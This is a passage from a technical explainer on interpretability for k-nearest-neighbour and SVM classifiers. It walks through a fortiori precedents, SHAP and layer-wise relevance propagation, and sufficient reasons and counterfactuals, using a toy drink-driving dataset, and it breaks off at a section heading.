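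Global-Sim also requires the case to be closer to the query than the unlike neighbour is. D fails this test (1.40 against 1.12), so the rule selects A, which is not an a fortiori case. Attr-Sim applies the same test to each feature and counts the passes. A, B, D and F each pass on one feature, and the rule selects D because it is the closest of them to C. A numeric value can pass even if it lies on the far side of the query from the unlike neighbour's value, although Bridge and Cummins write that it must lie between the two. For example, F passes on weight at 68 kg, which is lighter than the query, while C is heavier. None of the three rules uses the direction of a feature, so none guarantees an a fortiori case.

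On data from 127 people whom researchers breathalysed in Dublin pubs, Sim-Miss found no suitable case for 20% of queries, Global-Sim for 41%, and the expert's curves for only 5%. But 27 of 30 people found the Sim-Miss case more convincing than the one from the curves, and two preferred the one from the curves. Bridge and Cummins suspect that a crude treatment of meals made the curves' cases less convincing, because it treated "none" as equally different from "snack" and "full". All the predictions were correct, so the comparison measured how persuasive the cases were, not whether they help people notice errors.

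### Text that marks features for and against

D convinces only a reader who knows that extra weight lowers the alcohol level. A system can supply this knowledge in accompanying text. Doyle's thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, describes software that explains in writing why a case is suitable and which aspects of it are not. For A, such text could state that the lower weight made "over" more likely, which weakens the comparison. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Walsh and Cunningham, 2006) describes a system for treating bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children. The system shows similar text beside its precedents, with an estimate of its confidence.

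David McSherry's ProCon system marks feature values as evidence for or against the predicted label. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, explain that ProCon decides which way each value counts by using naive Bayes, a simple probability model that treats the features as independent given the label. They object that one model of the whole dataset can be wrong about some parts of the data. For example, blood alcohol rises for a while after the last drink and then falls, so an extra half hour is evidence for the label "over the limit" early on and against it later.

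Their own method estimates each feature's direction near the query. It makes many copies of the query, changes one feature in each, and gets the black-box model's prediction for every copy. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the query. The sign of each coefficient gives the feature's local direction. The coefficient's size gives the feature's importance, which the system also uses as a weight when it looks for the nearest training case. These directions describe the model and hold only near the query, so they can't justify a comparison with somebody on the other side of the alcohol peak.

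### Precedents that force a decision

Courts reason in a similar way when they hold that a stronger claim must succeed because a weaker one did. The philosopher John Horty formalised this in 2011 as the result model of precedential constraint. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) apply the model to training data by treating each labelled example as a decided case. As in the condition above, a stored case *forces* its label on a query if every feature of the query supports that label at least as strongly as in the stored case. If an assessor has rated a 30-year-old with 5 earlier offences as high-risk, a 24-year-old with 10 must also be rated high-risk, provided that youth and earlier offences both count towards high risk.

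A set of cases is *consistent* if no case forces the opposite label on another. A *landmark* is a case whose label no other case forces. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that the landmarks alone force every label that the full set forces. Among the six drinkers, the landmarks are C and D. D forces "over" on anyone who drank at least 5 units and weighs at most 84 kg, which covers A, B and F. C forces "under" on anyone who drank at most 4 units and weighs at least 75 kg, which covers E. The stored cases do not force a label on anyone else, including the 68 kg person.

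The Dutch national police have a system based on this model that helps staff classify web shops. The thesis *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning* adds a similarity measure because precedents alone leave many new cases undecided.

Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, handle undecided queries with a short debate. One side cites a precedent whose set of relevant differences from the query is as small as possible. The other side lists the features on which the query is weaker than the precedent, and the first side replies with features on which the query is stronger, which may compensate. The basic version gives no reason why they would. Prakken and Ratsma therefore present the result as the assumptions under which a decision can be justified, not as an account of how the classifier reached it.

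### How often precedents settle real data

For each case in a dataset, both groups checked which labels the other cases forced it to have. Their data included mushrooms (edible or poisonous), customers of a fictional telephone company (who stayed or cancelled) and applicants to master's programmes. Van Woerkom and colleagues also used the COMPAS data, which record whether people in the United States reoffended within two years of an arrest. Software set the direction of each feature, either from its own correlation with the label or from a logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all features together.

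| Dataset | Cases | Directions from | Others force the case's own label | Others force the opposite label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms (Prakken and Ratsma) | 8,124 | correlation | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| Customers (Prakken and Ratsma) | 7,032 | correlation | 91.5% | 51.6% |
| Applicants (Prakken and Ratsma) | 500 | correlation | 92.0% | 20.2% |
| Customers (van Woerkom and colleagues) | 7,010 | regression | 14.3% | 4.4% |
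| Applicants (van Woerkom and colleagues) | 500 | regression | 82.0% | 8.8% |
| COMPAS (van Woerkom and colleagues) | 5,873 | regression | 98.5% | 91.9% |

The last two columns can add up to more than 100% because precedents can force both labels on the same case. In Prakken and Ratsma's customer data, this happened to at least 43% of customers. For those customers, a system could show an a fortiori case for whichever answer the classifier gave.

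Prakken and Ratsma tested this on the predictions of real classifiers. In the customer data, a precedent forced the predicted label for 96.9% of the correct predictions and 93.5% of the wrong ones, so finding such a precedent is almost no evidence that a prediction is right. It is stronger evidence in the applicant data, where the figures were 95.1% and 68.8%.

Searching for precedents that support the opposite answer helps show how reliable a prediction is. The customer classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1 on customers with no opposing precedent and 0.72 on the rest (F1 combines precision and recall). Each customer had an average of 77 equally good precedents, so the choice of which one to display is rather arbitrary.

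The results depend heavily on how the directions are set. When van Woerkom and colleagues used correlations on the customer data, 82% of customers had supporting precedents and 41% had opposing ones. With regression, the shares fell to 14% and 4%. They count the higher consistency in regression's favour, but it arises largely because few customers can still be compared with one another, as 6,009 of the 7,010 are landmarks under regression.

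(Their 41% also differs from Prakken and Ratsma's 52%. They put this down to duplicate rows, but there were only 22 more rows in the earlier data, and deleting a duplicate leaves an identical case in place. The cause must be something else.)

### Exceptions and wrong labels

In the COMPAS data, a few unusual people account for most of the contradictions. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend, and his case implies "will not reoffend" for 1,765 people who did. A 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences did reoffend, and her case implies "will reoffend" for 2,296 people who did not. Both labels may well be right, since one person's conduct does not determine anyone else's.

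Van Woerkom and colleagues then reduced the data to age and earlier offences and relabelled each case using a fixed rule for predicting reoffending. All the contradictions disappeared, and six landmarks were enough to determine the label of every other case. A fortiori cases therefore work better for labels that follow a rule, or for the decisions of a consistent assessor, than for outcomes that depend heavily on chance.

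A wrong label has the same effect as a genuine exception. Suppose a clerk wrongly records a 90 kg person who drank 3 units as "over". This record lies 2.83 from the 70 kg drinker, so it has no vote in 3-NN. But used as a precedent, it implies that everyone who drank at least 3 units and weighs at most 90 kg is over the limit, including C and E, who were both under it. Bridge and Cummins warn that methods that search near the boundary are especially likely to pick noisy records, because these tend to lie at the edge of their class.

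Developers can delete the cases that cause the most conflicts. Prakken and Ratsma had to remove 16 of the 500 applicants and 798 of the 7,032 customers to make each dataset consistent. Like Wilson's editing rule, this deletes genuine exceptions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) points out that the facts alone do not settle a query when two precedents force opposite answers. A court can prefer the later decision or the higher court's, but rows in a training set usually have no such ranking.

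### Features without a direction, and too many features

Some features have no single direction. In Prakken and Ratsma's example, both high and low blood pressure suggest disease. In other cases the direction depends on a second feature. Van Woerkom and colleagues used data on an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be less than 50 distance units away if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 away if the spouse is an out-patient. In a version with only four features, one refused claim forced a refusal on every eligible claimant. When they removed distance, patient type and sex from the full data and relabelled the claims by the remaining conditions, no contradictions were left.

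Clear directions are still not enough if features interact. Rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. The result model assumes this never happens.

Cases that meet the condition on every feature can become rare when there are many features. If the query is average on every feature and the features vary independently, a random case meets the condition on two features one time in four, and on 20 features about once in a million. Such cases are often more common in real data, because features are correlated and many values tie. The mushroom data have 21 usable features, yet precedents forced the right label on nearly every mushroom. Having more cases also helps. In a random sample of 500 customers, precedents forced the right label on 62%, compared with 92% in the full data.

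Even a suitable case can have too many features to judge easily. Bridge and Cummins saw an expert struggle to judge explanation cases with 14 features. They suggest highlighting the important features or leaving out the minor ones, but warn that users may suspect the system of hiding something.

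## Scoring the features behind a nearest-neighbour decision

An expert comparing cases on 14 features would find it easier if they knew which features mattered most. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number, positive if the feature pushed the model towards its output and negative if it pushed the other way. These numbers are hard to get for k-NN, even though the distance formula shows how much each feature contributes to each distance. This is because the vote depends only on which cases are nearest, and a feature can change a distance a good deal without changing which cases are nearest.

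### Why gradients fail

Many attribution methods for neural networks start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. The output of k-NN changes only in jumps. With the six stored cases and k = 1, the model's output for a person who has drunk 5 units is "over" for any weight up to 72.5 kg, "under" between 72.5 and 73.9 kg, and "over" again for anyone heavier. (The "under" stretch is a mistake, since 5 divided by 73 is 0.068.) The gradient is zero between the jumps, so both features would score zero for the 70 kg drinker. At the jumps, the gradient doesn't exist.

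A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel has a smooth output, so it has a gradient. But Bley and colleagues point out that the output has peaks and dips close to the stored cases, where the gradient often does not point towards the boundary between the labels.

### Occlusion and SHAP

*Occlusion* avoids gradients by replacing one feature at a time with a neutral value, often the average, and running the model again. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, replaces features in combination. It uses the same Shapley formula that divided the credit among stored cases, with features in the place of cases. For the drinker there are only four combinations to run. The averages of the six stored cases are 5.17 units and 73.2 kg, and k is 1:

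| Units | Weight (kg) | Nearest case | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (real) | 70 (real) | A | over (+1) |
| 5.17 (average) | 70 (real) | A | over (+1) |
| 5 (real) | 73.2 (average) | C | under (−1) |
| 5.17 (average) | 73.2 (average) | B | over (+1) |

Occlusion gives weight all the credit and units a score of 0, because replacing the weight changes the output and replacing the units does not. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the real values can be restored. Restoring the weight has no effect if it comes first and raises the output by 2 if it comes second, so weight scores +1. Restoring the units lowers the output by 2 if they come first and has no effect if they come second, so units score −1.

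These signs agree with the true rule, since the drinker is lighter than average and has drunk slightly less than average. But they agree only because the average weight happens to fall in the narrow range where the model is wrong. With 75 kg as the replacement weight, occlusion would give both features zero. It also gives both zero with k = 3, because replacing either feature alone does not change the vote.

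The other drawback is computing time. With d features there are 2^d combinations, about a million for 20 features, so SHAP usually estimates the scores from a sample of orders. For an image of 784 pixels, even ten orders take 7,840 runs of the model. The time is manageable on small tables. In *Census income classification with scikit-learn*, a worked example from SHAP's documentation, explaining 1,000 k-NN predictions took 25 to 86 seconds.

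Some SVMs don't need the sampling. A Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per feature. In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) remove a feature by setting its factor to 1, as if the query matched every stored case on that feature. Computing all the exact Shapley values then takes time proportional to d², and the method needs no average or other value to replace the removed feature. The shortcut doesn't work for k-NN because the k-NN vote is not a product of this kind.

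### Rewriting the vote as a network

Bley and colleagues instead rewrite the trained classifier as a small neural network that always gives the same label as the original, and then use an attribution method designed for neural networks. The idea comes from *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019), which did this for k-means, an algorithm that groups unlabelled data. Neither version involves retraining.

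With two labels and an odd k, the winning label is the one whose q-th nearest case is closer to the query, where q = (k + 1)/2. For k = 3, this is the label whose second-nearest case is closer. One can therefore replace the vote with the difference between the squared distances from the query to each label's q-th nearest case. This difference changes smoothly as the query moves, except at kinks where those cases change.

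The network's first layer has one unit for each pair of opposite-class cases. Let $u_i$ be an "over" case and $u_j$ an "under" case, with the features already scaled as the distance function requires. The unit computes

$$z_{ij} = (x - m_{ij})^{\top} w_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = \frac{u_i + u_j}{2}, \qquad w_{ij} = 2(u_i - u_j)$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the midpoint between the two cases, and $w_{ij}$ points from the "under" case towards the "over" case. Multiplied out, $z_{ij}$ is the squared distance to the "under" case minus the squared distance to the "over" case. It is positive when the query is closer to the "over" case. The squares of the query's own features cancel in the subtraction, which is what makes the unit linear. (They cancel for the Euclidean distance used here, but not for a distance that adds up unsquared differences.)

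Two more layers pick out the pair that decides the vote:

$$h_j = \operatorname{rmax}^{q}_{i}\{z_{ij}\}, \qquad g(x) = \operatorname{rmin}^{q}_{j}\{h_j\}$$

The ranked maximum, rmax, takes the q-th largest value over the "over" cases, and the ranked minimum, rmin, takes the q-th smallest over the "under" cases. If g is positive, the output is "over". Four "over" cases and two "under" cases make eight units:

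| "Under" case | A | B | D | F | Largest | Second largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0.61 | 0.25 | −0.71 | −7.79 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| E | 4.36 | 4.00 | 3.04 | −4.04 | 4.36 | 4.00 |

With k = 1, g is the smaller of 0.61 and 4.36. The deciding pair is A and C, which gives a score of 1.25 − 0.64 = 0.61. With k = 3, g is the second smallest of 0.25 and 4.00, which is 4.00, and the deciding pair is B and E.

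The SVM version replaces the ranked maximum and minimum by smooth ones, because every support vector contributes to the sum. The smooth maximum is

$$\operatorname{smax}^{\gamma}\{a\} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \sum_i e^{\gamma a_i}$$

and the smooth minimum is the same formula with −γ in place of γ. Each unit also gets a constant, $\gamma^{-1}\log(\alpha_i/\alpha_j)$, for the weights that training gave its two cases. The label is again identical, although the size of g differs from the size of the SVM's own output.

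### Passing the score back to the features

The last step is *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes it as working backwards from a classifier's output and giving each input its share, one layer at a time. In the k-NN network, the score first goes back to the pairs, then from each pair to the features:

$$\mathcal{E}_\eta(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\, p_j\, (x - \eta\, m_{ij}) \odot w_{ij}$$

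The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication. The numbers $p_i$ and $p_j$ determine how much of the score each case receives, and η sets the reference point from which the method measures the query. At η = 1 the reference point is the midpoint between the two cases, and at η = 0 it is the origin.

For the drinker with k = 1, the score uses only A and C. In scaled units the query is (5, 7.0), A is (5, 6.2) and C is (4, 7.5), so the midpoint is (4.5, 6.85) and w is (2, −2.6). Units contribute 0.5 × 2 = +1.00 and weight contributes 0.15 × −2.6 = −0.39, for a score of 0.61. Comparing squared differences gives the same numbers. The drinker matches A exactly on units and differs from C by one. Weight counts towards "under" because the drinker is 8 kg from A and 5 kg from C.

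SHAP gave the opposite signs. Both calculations are right, but SHAP compares the drinker with an average person and LRP compares A with C. A reader who sees only "weight: −0.39" could easily think that weighing 70 kg makes somebody less likely to be over the limit, when the score means only that 70 is nearer to 75 than to 62.

The method is cheap because the sum over pairs splits in two. At the midpoint, the score of each feature is

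$$\sum_j p_j (x - u_j)^2 - \sum_i p_i (x - u_i)^2$$

so the computer goes through the cases once and never has to list the pairs. The scores at η = 0 split in the same way, and any other η is a weighted average of those two results. Each takes about as much work as one evaluation of the classifier, so the full explanation costs about two evaluations, however many features there are.

### How far the settings matter

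In their tests, Bley and colleagues use η = 0.8 for k-NN and spread the score evenly over a band of neighbours on either side of the q-th. The width of the band on each side is (k − 1)/2. They chose these settings on artificial datasets. On the six drinkers the choice makes a large difference:

| Setting | Units | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1, midpoint | +1.00 | −0.39 |
| k = 1, η = 0.8, origin at the average person | +0.73 | −0.15 |
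| k = 3, midpoint, deciding pair only (B and E) | +3.00 | +1.00 |
| k = 3, midpoint, band of neighbours | +2.17 | −0.24 |

The output is "over" in every row, but the score for weight changes sign twice. The band at k = 3 includes A, B and D on one side and C and E on the other, and its two scores add up to 1.93 instead of 4.00. Spreading the score over more cases makes an explanation less dependent on one pair, but the scores then no longer add up exactly to g.

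A similar score has proved unstable on real data. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) took a set number of nearest neighbours from each class and scored each feature by its average distance to the neighbours from the other class minus its average distance to those from the predicted class. They then altered each query slightly and measured how well the feature rankings agreed, where 100% means perfect agreement. Average agreement for the k-NN scores ranged from 52% to 83% across five datasets, against 79% to 98% for an attribution method on a neural network. They suggest that the neighbours from the other class cause the instability, because these can be far away when the query is not near the boundary, and conclude that k-NN needs a better score. They did not test LRP, but its midpoint version also relies on neighbours from the other class, so it may well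 have the same weakness.

### The removal test

Bley and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets by removing features from the highest score to the lowest. If the scores are right, the label should change early. After each removal they recorded +1 if the label was unchanged and −1 if it had changed, then averaged these values over all removals, so a lower average is better. They say they set aside 300 examples per dataset for this, but they must have used fewer for the breast cancer data, which have only 286.

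For k-NN, LRP came out ahead of both occlusion and SHAP on nine of the 11 datasets. A selection:

| Dataset | k | Occlusion | SHAP | LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 7 | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.189 |
| BreastMNIST | 9 | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.267 |
| Diabetes risk | 3 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.278 |
| Raisin | 19 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.623 |
| Car evaluation | 5 | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.111 |
| Rice | 25 | 0.727 | 0.661 | 0.683 |

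PneumoniaMNIST, a set of medical images with 784 pixels each, shows the largest gain. A score of 0.189 means that the original label remained at about 59% of the removal steps, compared with 93% for SHAP's 0.850. Changing one pixel almost never changes a vote among seven neighbours, so occlusion gives almost no information about which pixels matter. SHAP ran with only ten random orders, which is few for 784 pixels. More orders would presumably have narrowed the gap but required more computation.

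SHAP did better than LRP on the car evaluation and rice datasets. Bley and colleagues call the differences in LRP's favour highly significant, but LRP's lead on the raisin and real-estate datasets was smaller than the standard deviation they report. LRP was clearly better on the images and on about half of the tabular datasets.

The SVM results are closer. LRP was best on six datasets, second on two and third on three. Its gains were largest where the SVM was strongly nonlinear. When the two parts of the method were tested separately on SVMs, rewriting the model as a network improved a simple gradient method on every dataset, and adding the LRP rules improved it further.

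The result of such a test depends on what replaces a removed feature. If the test used averages, removing the drinker's weight first, as SHAP suggests, would change the output at once, while removing units first, as LRP suggests, would never change it. SHAP would score better because it uses the same averages as the test. Bley and colleagues avoid this by drawing replacement values that fit the features still present. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds a trade-off in tests on images, where the replacements that remove the most information also make the image unlike the training data most quickly. A change of label may then reflect how unusual the input is more than how important the feature is.

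### What makes a white wine good

To show what the scores can reveal, Bley and colleagues explained predictions about the quality of Portuguese white wines. The model, an SVM rather than k-NN, used chemical measurements to predict whether a wine's rating was above or below 5 out of 10. An earlier analysis of the same data had ranked the measurements by importance but did not show whether more of each made the wine better or worse.

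Bley and colleagues trained one SVM with a very small γ, which makes it almost linear, and one with a larger γ. The almost linear model gave each measurement a roughly constant effect. In the other, the effect of sugar depended on chloride, a measure of salt. A moderate amount of sugar was best in wines low in chloride, but more sugar always counted against a high rating in wines high in chloride. Acidity counted in favour of sweet wines and against wines with little sugar. Bley and colleagues suggest that sugar may make salty wines taste saltier.

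This is a good use of the scores, because nobody could see such a pattern in a list of support vectors. But the scores describe the model, and the results for sugar differed between two models trained on the same wines. The link with saltiness is a hypothesis to test in a tasting experiment.

The scores also depend on how people describe the inputs. In their other example, Bley and colleagues trained models to predict how unevenly electric charge is spread over a molecule. Oxygen atoms at the edge of the molecule were important in both models, but long distances between atoms scored higher with one description of the molecules, and short distances scored higher with another.

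### What the scores leave out

A feature score takes the distance function as given, so it doesn't show whether another distance function would be better. If the drink-drive formula divided kilograms by 5 instead of 10, 1-NN would still output "over" for the drinker, but the nearest case would be B instead of A. The score for units would fall from +1.00 to 0, and the score for weight would rise from −0.39 to +1.00.

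Scores can still expose a bad distance function to someone who knows the subject. In SHAP's census example, the model predicts whether people earn over $50,000 a year, and the programmer deliberately multiplied the occupation column by 1,000. Occupation then dominated the scores because its differences were much larger than those in the other columns. After the programmer put all the columns on a common scale, marital status scored highest. That is more plausible, but both columns hold category codes, so the distance between two marital statuses still depends on how somebody numbered them.

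When a model measures distance between embeddings, a scoring method has to trace the scores back through the network that produced the embeddings to reach features a person can understand.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether passing a removal test makes scores useful to people, using 1,150 participants and six attribution methods for neural networks that classify images. Participants studied images together with the network's outputs and maps of the important regions, then predicted its outputs on new images without the maps. When the network used the background to tell huskies from wolves, the best maps raised participants' accuracy from 63% to 84% by the last session. No method helped when the network was confusing two species of fox.

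Scores on a removal test were a poor guide to which methods helped, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues think the trouble with the foxes was that a map shows which parts of a photograph affected the network's output but not what the network detected there. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) likewise found, for heat maps on time series, that more correct explanations did not necessarily help people predict the model. Neither experiment used k-NN, and highlighting part of a table is more informative than highlighting part of a photograph because a table's columns are named. Even so, the drinker can't work out from a score of +1.00 for units how many fewer units would have changed the output, or whether the number of units alone was enough to settle it. Barceló and colleagues study counterfactuals and sufficient reasons, which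 answer those questions directly.

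## Sufficient reasons and the smallest change that flips the answer

A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values in the query guarantee the output, whatever the other features are. If "drank 5 units" were a sufficient reason for "over", the drinker's weight would make no difference. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the query that the model labels differently. People usually want the closest one, which changes the query least. Both kinds of explanation can be tested on the model. A single input that has the same values for those features but gets a different output refutes a supposed sufficient reason, and running the model once on the changed query can confirm a counterfactual.

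### Three bits

Barceló and colleagues illustrate the definition of a sufficient reason with three-bit inputs. All eight possible inputs are stored cases and k is 1, so every input gets its own stored label. The inputs 011, 101 and 111 are positive, and the other five are negative. In other words, an input is positive if its third bit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. The query is 000, which is negative.

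The third bit alone is a sufficient reason, because every input that ends in 0 is negative. The first two bits together are another, because 000 and 001 are both negative. Neither the first bit nor the second is sufficient alone, because 011 shares the query's first bit, 101 shares its second, and both are positive.

A sufficient reason is *minimal* if dropping any one of its features would make it insufficient. It is *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. The first two bits are a minimal reason but not a minimum one, because the third bit is sufficient on its own.

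The closest counterfactuals are 011 and 101, each two bits away from the query. The first changes bits 2 and 3, and the second changes bits 1 and 3. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes how such sets of changes determine the sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every set of changes that can alter the output, since otherwise all the features in that set would be free to change. Bit 3 belongs to both sets, and bits 1 and 2 belong to one each, so the two minimal reasons are bit 3 alone and bits 1 and 2 together.

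### Dropping features one at a time

A greedy algorithm finds a minimal sufficient reason. It starts with all the features, which together are always sufficient, and removes them one at a time, putting a feature back if the remaining ones are not sufficient. One pass is enough, because if the algorithm can't drop a feature from a set, it can't drop it from a subset either.

The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the bits. If it tries bit 1 first, it drops bits 1 and 2 and ends with bit 3. If it tries bit 3 first, it ends with bits 1 and 2. Two people with the same query and output could therefore receive correct explanations that have no feature in common.

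Each step must test whether a set of features is sufficient. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues give a short test that works with the city-block distance, which adds up the differences without squaring them, and the Hamming distance, which counts the features on which two inputs differ. For every stored case with the other label, the computer builds a hybrid that takes the query's values on the chosen features and the stored case's values on the rest. If all the hybrids keep the original label, the set is sufficient. To test bit 3, the computer changes the last bit of 011, 101 and 111 to 0. This gives 010, 100 and 110, which are all negative.

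The test works because moving an input towards a stored case reduces its distance to that case by at least as much as it reduces its distance to any other. So if some input with the chosen values gets the other label, the hybrid made from that input's nearest stored case gets it too.

This isn't true of the Euclidean distance, which the drink-drive example uses, so the Euclidean test has to use linear programming, a standard method for finding out whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. With the units fixed at 5 and k = 1, the hybrids made from C and E weigh 75 and 80 kg, and the model outputs "over" for both. But it outputs "under" for 5 units and 73 kg, so the units alone are not a sufficient reason. The drinker's weight isn't sufficient either, because the model outputs "under" for 4 units at 70 kg. The only sufficient reason is therefore both features together, which just tells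 the drinker that neither was enough alone.

### Finding the closest counterfactual

Under the Euclidean distance, the inputs closer to one stored case than to another lie on one side of a straight line midway between the two, or of a flat surface if there are more than two features. The 1-NN model outputs "under" wherever C or E is closer than all four "over" cases. C and E therefore each have a region bounded by straight lines, and the closest counterfactual is the nearest point in either region. Finding the nearest point in such a region is a convex quadratic programming problem, which fast algorithms can solve.

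The line midway between A and C passes closest to the drinker. In the last section, the score for this pair was 0.61 and its vector w was (2, −2.6), so the distance to the line is

$$\frac{0.61}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2.6^2}} = 0.19$$

The nearest point on the line is 4.89 units and 71.5 kg. E's region is 0.87 away, so C's region supplies the closest counterfactual. (A and C tie exactly on the line. If ties go to "over", the counterfactual has to lie a hair's breadth beyond it.)

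A larger k means more regions. With k = 3, the output is "under" if C and E are both closer than all but one of the "over" cases. Any of the four "over" cases can be the exception, so there are four regions, and the nearest point in any of them is 4.27 units and 68.5 kg. With 500 stored cases of each label, there are 500 regions for k = 1 and about 62 million for k = 3. Barceló and colleagues prove that, under widely believed assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth with k. *Nearest Neighbors Counterfactuals* (Magagnini and De Leone, 2025) also finds counterfactuals for k-NN by solving an optimisation problem. Barceló and colleagues call its algorithm very similar to theirs.

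### Which explanations are fast to compute

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard each task is to compute for odd values of k. In the table, "fast" means that, for a fixed k, there is an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. "Hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Task | Euclidean | City-block | Hamming (binary features) |
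| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closest counterfactual, any k | fast | hard | hard |
| Minimal sufficient reason, k = 1 | fast | fast | fast |
| Minimal sufficient reason, k ≥ 3 | fast | hard | hard |
| Minimum sufficient reason, k = 1 | hard | hard | hard |
| Minimum sufficient reason, k ≥ 3 | hard | hard | harder still |

The bottom right entry belongs to a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, whose hardest problems probably remain difficult even with a perfect solver for ordinary hard problems. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites earlier results showing that finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard for a decision tree and $\Sigma_2^p$-hard for a neural network. By this measure, k-NN on binary features is as difficult to explain as a neural network, despite its reputation for being self-explanatory.

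With Hamming distance and k ≥ 3, it is hard even to decide whether the model gives any input the other label. A person can follow every step of one prediction and still have no practical way to answer that question.

These are worst-case results, so particular datasets may be much easier. Accepting a less than optimal answer also helps in some cases. With k = 1, a simple search finds the nearest unlike neighbour, which is itself a counterfactual unless an identical case has a different label. It may be far from optimal, though. C is six times as far from the drinker as the closest counterfactual. For k-NN models that predict a number from binary inputs, however, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a roughly optimal counterfactual unless P = NP.

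### Why the distance function matters

Suppose a search changes the query a little at a time and compares the query's distances to one "over" case and one "under" case. With Euclidean distance, each kilogram added to the query's weight changes the difference between the two squared distances by the same amount. The search can therefore work out the best combination of changes to all the features at once.

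Under the city-block distance, changing the weight affects the comparison only while it lies between the weights of the two stored cases. Outside that range, both distances grow or shrink equally. A feature may need a large change before there is any gain, and changing it beyond the far end of the range adds nothing more, so the search has to select which features are worth changing. Barceló and colleagues show that this is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. The problem is hard even with one stored case of each label, because the difficulty comes from the number of features.

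The smallest change is hard to find under Hamming distance for another reason. For binary features, Hamming distance equals the squared Euclidean distance, so the boundaries are just as straight. But the nearest point in a region often has values such as 0.4, and a binary feature can only be 0 or 1, so the search again has to choose which features to change.

The hybrid test for sufficient reasons also fails when k ≥ 3. An input then gets the other label only if at least two stored cases with that label are close, and moving the input towards one may move it away from the other.

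The distance function also affects the explanation. If the drink-drive model used the city-block distance with k = 1, "drank 5 units" would be a sufficient reason for "over", because A or D would be closer than C at every weight. The closest counterfactual would also no longer be unique. Drinking 0.35 units less at 70 kg would change the output, and so would drinking 0.05 units less and weighing 3 kg more, which is the same total distance away.

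### Solving the hard cases anyway

Software for hard search problems can often handle data of moderate size. Barceló and colleagues tested two kinds on 1-NN models with binary features: integer quadratic programming, which minimises a squared distance over whole numbers, and a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

The SAT version uses the fact that, under Hamming distance, an input is closer to case o than to case s exactly when it agrees with o on more than half of the features on which the two cases differ. The solver needs one such condition for every pair of cases with opposite labels, so 500 cases of each label produce 250,000 conditions. It then searches for the fewest bit changes that satisfy them.

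Barceló and colleagues write in their introduction that explanations take under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points, but their results section mentions only up to a thousand points. Integer programming scaled much better than SAT on random data, though the comparison was not quite fair because integer programming ran on eight processor threads and the SAT solver on one. All of these tests used k = 1.

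In Barceló and colleagues' best-known example, a 1-NN model learned to tell handwritten fours from nines. It correctly labelled a test image as a four, and the closest counterfactual changed 13 of the 784 pixels to flip the label to nine. They say these pixels match key differences between the shapes of the two digits. This is far easier to understand than two images with no indication of which pixels mattered, but it is only one example, and they did not test whether such pictures help people.

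In *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues addressed larger values of k under the city-block distance. Their first technique discards stored cases that are too far away to matter. For the drinker, with k = 1 and the Euclidean distance, it might start from a counterfactual of 4.69 units at 70 kg, which is 0.31 from the drinker. A better counterfactual must be closer than that. Since A is 0.80 from the drinker, the better counterfactual can be at most 1.11 from A. Any stored case more than 1.41 from the drinker would be further from that counterfactual than A is, so it could not be the nearest. This rules out E and F.

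Their second technique solves a simplified problem first. It leaves out most cases with the unwanted label and treats those with the wanted label as a few large groups. If the solution also works on the full data, it must be optimal, because simplifying the problem never increases the smallest change required. If it doesn't, the algorithm adds the failed solution's nearest neighbours and solves the problem again.

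Contardo and colleagues tested these ideas on samples from nine datasets, with up to 4,000 stored cases and k between 5 and 35. The average running time fell by 42%, from 780 to 451 seconds. They counted runs that had not finished after an hour as taking exactly an hour, so the true reduction is uncertain. An average of seven and a half minutes is acceptable for a written loan decision but too slow for someone waiting at a counter.

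Some other models are much quicker to explain. A tree ensemble, which combines many decision trees, divides the input space into rectangular boxes. The closest counterfactual is the nearest point in a box with another label. The method in *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, 2026) finds this point within milliseconds.

### Advice that leaves the drinker over the limit

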